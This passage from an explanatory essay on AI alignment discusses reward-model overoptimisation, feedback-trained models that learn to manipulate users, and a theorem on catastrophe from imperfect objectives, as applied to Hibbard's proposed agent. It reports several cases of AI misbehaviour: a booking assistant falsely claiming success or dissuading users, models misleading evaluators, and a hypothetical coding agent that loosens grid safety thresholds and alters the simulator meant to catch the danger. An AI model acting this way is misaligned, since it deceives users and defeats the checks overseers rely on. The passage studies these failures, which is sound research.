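to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The new data reduces the errors that come from unfamiliar outputs but not the ordinary disappointment from picking the best of many noisy estimates.

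Fresh ratings don't help if the raters are wrong. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback on the latest model in every round, and the harmful behaviour increased because the susceptible users kept approving of it. They tried two safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in one setting it made the manipulation subtler. Without the filter, a booking assistant that could not complete a booking learned to tell users that it had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking.

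Better ratings would address the cause more directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, the models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. But for most important questions, nobody has a known correct answer to check against. Researchers have proposed giving evaluators AI assistants that criticise an answer, break the task into parts, generate tests or debate the other side. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Giving raters more time was not enough, since the reward model in the top row of the table was trained on data from raters who had no time limit and still produced the largest rise in evaluators' overall error rate.

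Unlike human evaluators, Hibbard's simulated judges could spend years examining a future, consult simulated experts and visit places chosen at random, so they would be less likely to miss a poisoned river. But the agent would have to predict the results of a long investigation that no real person had carried out, and the survey studies provide almost no evidence about how accurate such predictions would be.

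### From reward models to an agent that plans

The selection effect is a mathematical result, so it applies equally to a language model that picks among answers and an agent that plans over simulated judgements. The measured curves are much less transferable, because they come from experiments with short texts, modest amounts of search and a gold score that the researchers could look up. Nobody would have a gold score for a future society, so designers would not see when further optimisation began to do harm.

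Hibbard's agent might in some ways do better than these experiments suggest. A reward model scores any input, whereas a good simulation of Ana could notice that a future was strange, look around and find out what was wrong. But the agent would search far more widely than these experiments did, and its mistakes would be much harder to undo, because people could be stuck in a bad future when they could simply have discarded a bad answer.

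*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a very capable agent that chooses outcomes by an imperfect learned objective. In one example, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It also modifies the simulator that would have revealed the danger. Random behaviour would have been harmless here, because causing a catastrophic blackout takes skill.

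They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to be safe. Roughly, it is

(1/p) × (information needed to identify one safe outcome)

where p is the highest average chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. If only one outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. But that outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designers also need alternatives. If p is one in a million, they need about a million of them, or 10 million bits. That is only about a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes.

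The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, and human values violate it, since someone who objects to a famine in one country will also object to one in another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally valued outcomes, but the groups must still be independent of each other. A simulated person can judge outcomes that nobody listed in advance, so the theorem may greatly overstate the difficulty for Hibbard's agent. It would apply more closely to futures so strange that people's existing judgements gave no guidance.

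Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information there is some objective and some degree of restraint with which the agent does better than it could without information. Their theorems cover only fixed objectives and do not settle whether continual updating would prevent catastrophe. Hibbard's regular updates would let his agent learn that people disliked a future it had overrated, but only after it had started to create that future, and by then the damage might be permanent.
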